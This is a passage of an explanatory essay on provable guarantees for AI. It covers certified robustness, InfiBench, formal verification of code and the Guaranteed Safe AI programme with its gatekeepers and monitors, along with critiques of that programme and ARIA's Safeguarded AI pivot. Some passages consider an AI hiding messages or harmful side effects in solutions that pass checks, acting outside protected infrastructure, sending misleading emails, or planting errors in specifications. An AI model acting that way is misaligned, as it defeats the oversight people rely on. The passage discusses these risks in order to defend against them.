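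Certified robustness rises later in the response, even though small differences might be expected to accumulate. The researchers inspected the responses and found that well-aligned models tend to refuse or fall back on standard phrases, such as an apology for being unable to help. The models agree because they all give the same stock answer, so the high figures for later tokens show little about how stable a long and useful answer would be.

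The method also requires a lot of computation. For the guarantee about harmful responses, the user has to prompt every model again at each token, so 100 models and a response of 60 tokens would require 6,000 prompts. The certificate covers changes to training data, so it gives no protection against jailbreaks, which change only the prompt.

*CertMoE* (2026) continues the work on input changes by adapting smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. A certifier for such a model has to account for the fact that a changed input may reach different subnetworks.

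### Generated code: scores and proofs

Code is a more promising target for guarantees than ordinary text, because people can often state precisely what a program should do. Li's curriculum vitae lists research internships on program generation at Fujitsu in 2021 and Microsoft in 2022, and an unfinished project to build a language model for code. But his main published contribution on language models and code is a benchmark, InfiBench (2024).

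InfiBench consists of 234 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. Models answer in free text, and the benchmark scores their answers using rules that human experts wrote for the questions. A rule might require an answer to mention a particular function. This makes the scoring repeatable and avoids using another language model as the judge. Li and his co-authors evaluated over 100 models and studied how scores change with model size.

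A high InfiBench score is evidence that a model gives useful answers to questions like these. It does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct, because a wrong answer can satisfy the rules, and it proves nothing about questions outside the benchmark. Li considers this kind of test insufficient for safety-critical systems, but it is enough for comparing models.

Li also co-authored a 2024 preprint that evaluates how well models write code from examples that the user supplies over several rounds. Examples are a weak specification. If a user asks for a function that turns 2 into 4, doubling and squaring both fit. More examples can rule out one of them, but no finite list rules out every unwanted program.

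Formal verification of software closes this gap with a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. For a function that sorts a list, the specification could require the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a function that always returned an empty list would meet the specification. The proof covers every possible list, including those no tester would have tried.

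Neither Li's curriculum vitae nor his laboratory's publication list includes a paper that formally verifies generated code. His plan to combine certification with program analysis is related, but it concerns proofs about systems that contain a neural network. When a language model writes a conventional program, the proof can concern the program alone, so the model doesn't need to be certified. The guarantee is just as strong even if the model is unreliable and its possible outputs are practically endless, because a proof checker rejects any proof that fails.

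Language models can also write the proofs, which have traditionally required a lot of expert time. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took human experts about 20 person-years. Attempting a proof can expose bugs, because a program that violates its specification cannot be proved correct until someone fixes it.

The value of a proof depends on its specification. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is rarely practical to show with tests. But the program may still compute the wrong result, and the proof does not apply to larger inputs.

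## Whether guarantees can reach advanced AI

In the last chapter of his thesis, Li acknowledges that it is always hard to foresee every threat to a system in use, and that an attacker need not stay within the range a certificate covers. Certified methods therefore cannot provide "a full certificate of trustworthiness, but just a relatively strong one".

Li answers with a three-stage roadmap, which also appears in his research statement. Researchers would first find, define and certify more properties that matter to society. For example, he asks whether people can build a self-driving car or robot guaranteed to be "universally safe" in the physical world. Researchers would then certify several properties of one system at once, since most current methods handle only one, and find out whether some properties come at the expense of others. The last stage is "meta-trustworthiness", in which a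 system would match human trustworthiness under every existing notion, such as robustness, fairness and privacy, and under notions that nobody has proposed yet.

### Can a guarantee cover properties nobody has stated?

Taken literally, meta-trustworthiness conflicts with Li's own account of certification. A certifier needs a set of allowed changes and a quantity to bound. Neither is defined for a property that nobody has stated, so that property cannot be proved.

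A weaker reading makes more sense, because people can derive new guarantees from a sufficiently general one. Li co-developed LOT, a way of building networks whose output never changes by more than the input does. If such a network's score is 0.5 above the threshold for a decision, no change to the input smaller than 0.5 can reverse the decision, whether the cause is an attacker, a scratched lens or something nobody has thought of. But the guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of failure, including unforeseen ones, so the network could still treat two groups of people unfairly.

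Some properties also exclude each other. For example, several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold when an outcome is more frequent in one group than in another, unless the predictions are perfect. No system could then satisfy every existing definition of fairness, let alone every future one. Li raises the possibility of such trade-offs in his second stage, but his third stage works only if they matter little. Meta-trustworthiness is therefore more plausible as a training goal than as a property to certify.

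### A more ambitious programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's output would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

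Without a world model, one can only verify relations between a system's inputs and outputs. For example, one could prove that an AI controlling a power grid never orders a generator to exceed its rated power. To prove that no power line will overheat, one also needs a model of how current flows through the grid.

The AI can remain a black box. In the version that co-author Steve Omohundro favours, an AI of any size proposes an action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares real observations with the world model. If the two diverge, a simpler backup system takes over.

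Li does not appear to have commented on this programme, so any comparison with his work is an outside reading.

| | Li's certification | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proof | Usually a trained network | Usually the AI's outputs, or the AI together with its safeguards |
| Situations covered | A mathematical set, such as all images within a perturbation radius | Everything the world model allows |
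| Property to prove | Usually a relation between input and output | Usually a statement about effects in the world |
| Main assumption | The set includes the changes that matter | The world model is accurate or errs on the side of caution |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank different versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. On their scales, Li's deterministic methods combine a strong verifier (level 9, where the top is 10) with a narrow specification (level 3, where the top is 7). His certificates need no world model, because a proof about pixels holds whatever the world is like. For the same reason, they cannot show that a car will avoid a crash. His work on rotated images goes slightly further by modeling how one physical change affects what a camera records.

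A level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context. To end in a proof, Li's third stage would need something like that specification.

### Objections about size and about the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is wildly beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Nora Ammann, another of the programme's authors, largely agrees. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), she replies that the programme seeks guarantees only about the formal world model, which might contain small networks, and not about large networks. Her reply answers the objection for guaranteed safe AI but not for Li, who wants to certify large models directly and faces the barriers of scale and tightness.

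The world model attracts more criticism. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

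Guarantees are harder still in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that DNA synthesis machines could come with a proof that they cannot produce certain pathogens. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell.

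Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, a proof can use a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, as long as that is true. For viruses, she proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect people, and nobody needs to simulate a body. The check would also reject some useful sequences, such as gene therapies, and it covers only infection. Dickson had already noted that a sequence could do harm in other ways, for instance if someone inserted it directly into a cell's DNA.

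Omohundro would avoid the biology by having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and then proving that the machine makes nothing else. That proof is much easier, but the guarantee is only as good as the board's list. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about world models in general, saying that they move the problem around without solving it. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

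Dickson also accuses defenders of expecting failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below, replied that a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

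So the programme does not depend on certainty, but someone has to know ε, which the proof does not supply. The guarantee also weakens quickly over time. Ammann proposes verifying only a short period at a time. The verifier would check that the backup system could still return everything to safety after the next step or two, and would repeat the check as the system runs.

### Objections about specifying harm

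Dalrymple and colleagues themselves describe how hard it is to specify harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well until a capable system optimises for it and finds the cases where the two differ. Dickson adds that even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

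Ammann replies that engineers often don't need a general definition of harm, because they can specify which states a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line. She also argues that most approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty, and that outsiders can at least inspect a written specification. But she concedes that the programme is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. This is a large concession, since the most capable AI systems today are built on language models.

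Hatfield-Dodds objects to how defenders combine these claims. They discuss feasibility in closed, well-understood domains but justify the programme's importance by the need for guarantees about current or near-future AI. He acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people. Max Tegmark, for example, goes further than Ammann by proposing, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, to make artificial general intelligence illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds. If Ammann is right about chatbots, a general system that works through open conversation might never qualify by this route.

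Specification is difficult even for software alone. In the discussion under Dickson's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter distinguishes between proving that a program resists attack and proving that it harms nothing else. The second proof would have to rule out every harmless-looking sequence of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. Omohundro says in the same discussion that he wants to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, which means proving that the database is secure, not that every program is harmless. Another participant calls this a partial solution at best, because a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

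A capable AI might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that passes every check. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only supply that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would allow such proofs. Open-ended tasks such as writing or design could not meet the requirement because they have many acceptable answers.

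### Trusting the proof, and the limits of any proof

Dickson's last objection is that a valid proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. A buyer cannot easily confirm that every circuit matches the design, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the system at all. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware, but she still listed this as an open challenge in 2026.

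Two papers from 2026 concern theoretical limits on guarantees. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that for any sound verification system whose proofs a computer can list, some cases contain more information than the system can capture, however much computing power it has. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* states a related theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents.

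Omohundro had already answered an older argument of this kind, based on the proof that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. Engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, he replied, because they can design systems to be verifiable. The same reply works here. Like an incomplete certifier, a gatekeeper will reject the safe programs it cannot certify, but it need not approve any unsafe ones. It could become impractical if it rejected most of what people need.

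### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple directed it from its launch in 2024. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding to develop guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

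In November 2025, Dalrymple stopped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI. He explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he now thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the cancelled part to tools for modelling and proof.

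ARIA later cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency says progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. A safer way of using AI would reduce risk less if people could use equally powerful models without it.

Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, now an adviser, as director. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove properties of widely used software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

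The new focus fits Dickson's prediction that formal verification would remain most useful for code. But ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to any failure to build world models, so Dickson's objection remains largely untested. The cancelled round might have provided the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds wanted.

### What cheap proofs change

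The clearest change since 2024 is in how much work proofs take. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes turning from formal verification to random testing because verification did not scale. The seL4 core has 8,700 lines of code, but its proofs take up about 165,000 lines, and adding one feature took about a person-year of further proof work. Donaldson considers the leading models of late 2025 a step change. With their help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs that he had never used.

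In her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann reports that general-purpose AI has also produced a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, along with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

This weakens the objection that proofs need too much expert labour. It also counts against Dickson's forecast that major AI support for verification would arrive only with superintelligence, at least where the threat is an attack on software. However, Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help as much with modelling and specification, and there is less evidence of its help with those. Ammann writes in the same letter that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard". Even the zlib theorem does not fully describe what users want, because a program that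 copied every file without compressing it would also satisfy the theorem.

Reducing the expert work that proofs require does not remove the difficulty of certifying large networks either, because the main obstacle was always computing time. In the revised thesis, Ammann accepts that directly proving a network will keep a power grid stable may be infeasible, and she proposes neural certificates instead. One kind is a learned function that works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If its value always falls as the system moves, the system must settle and cannot escape. Training finds a suitable function, and a checker confirms that its value always falls. If the function is a small network, the checker has to bound that network over a whole region, which is the kind of problem that α,β-CROWN solves. Li's methods could therefore be useful in guaranteed safe AI even if they never scale to the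 largest models.

For advanced AI, guarantees are more likely to cover the software around the models than the models themselves. Donaldson's new ARIA-funded project, Keystone, aims to build verified infrastructure for running language models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, gives the example of proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems. Such a proof would hold however the agent behaved, but the agent could still misuse its access, for example by sending a misleading email.

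AI may also help people write better specifications. Ammann suggests assistants that propose edits and produce surprising counterexamples, so that people notice what they left out. She does not want AI to write the specifications alone, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could put an error into the world model that a proof checker would not catch. People would have to audit the specifications and assumptions, but AI agents would produce far more material than a human team could read. In the revised thesis, she writes that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. To that extent, the guarantees would rely on the good behaviour of the AI systems that help write them.
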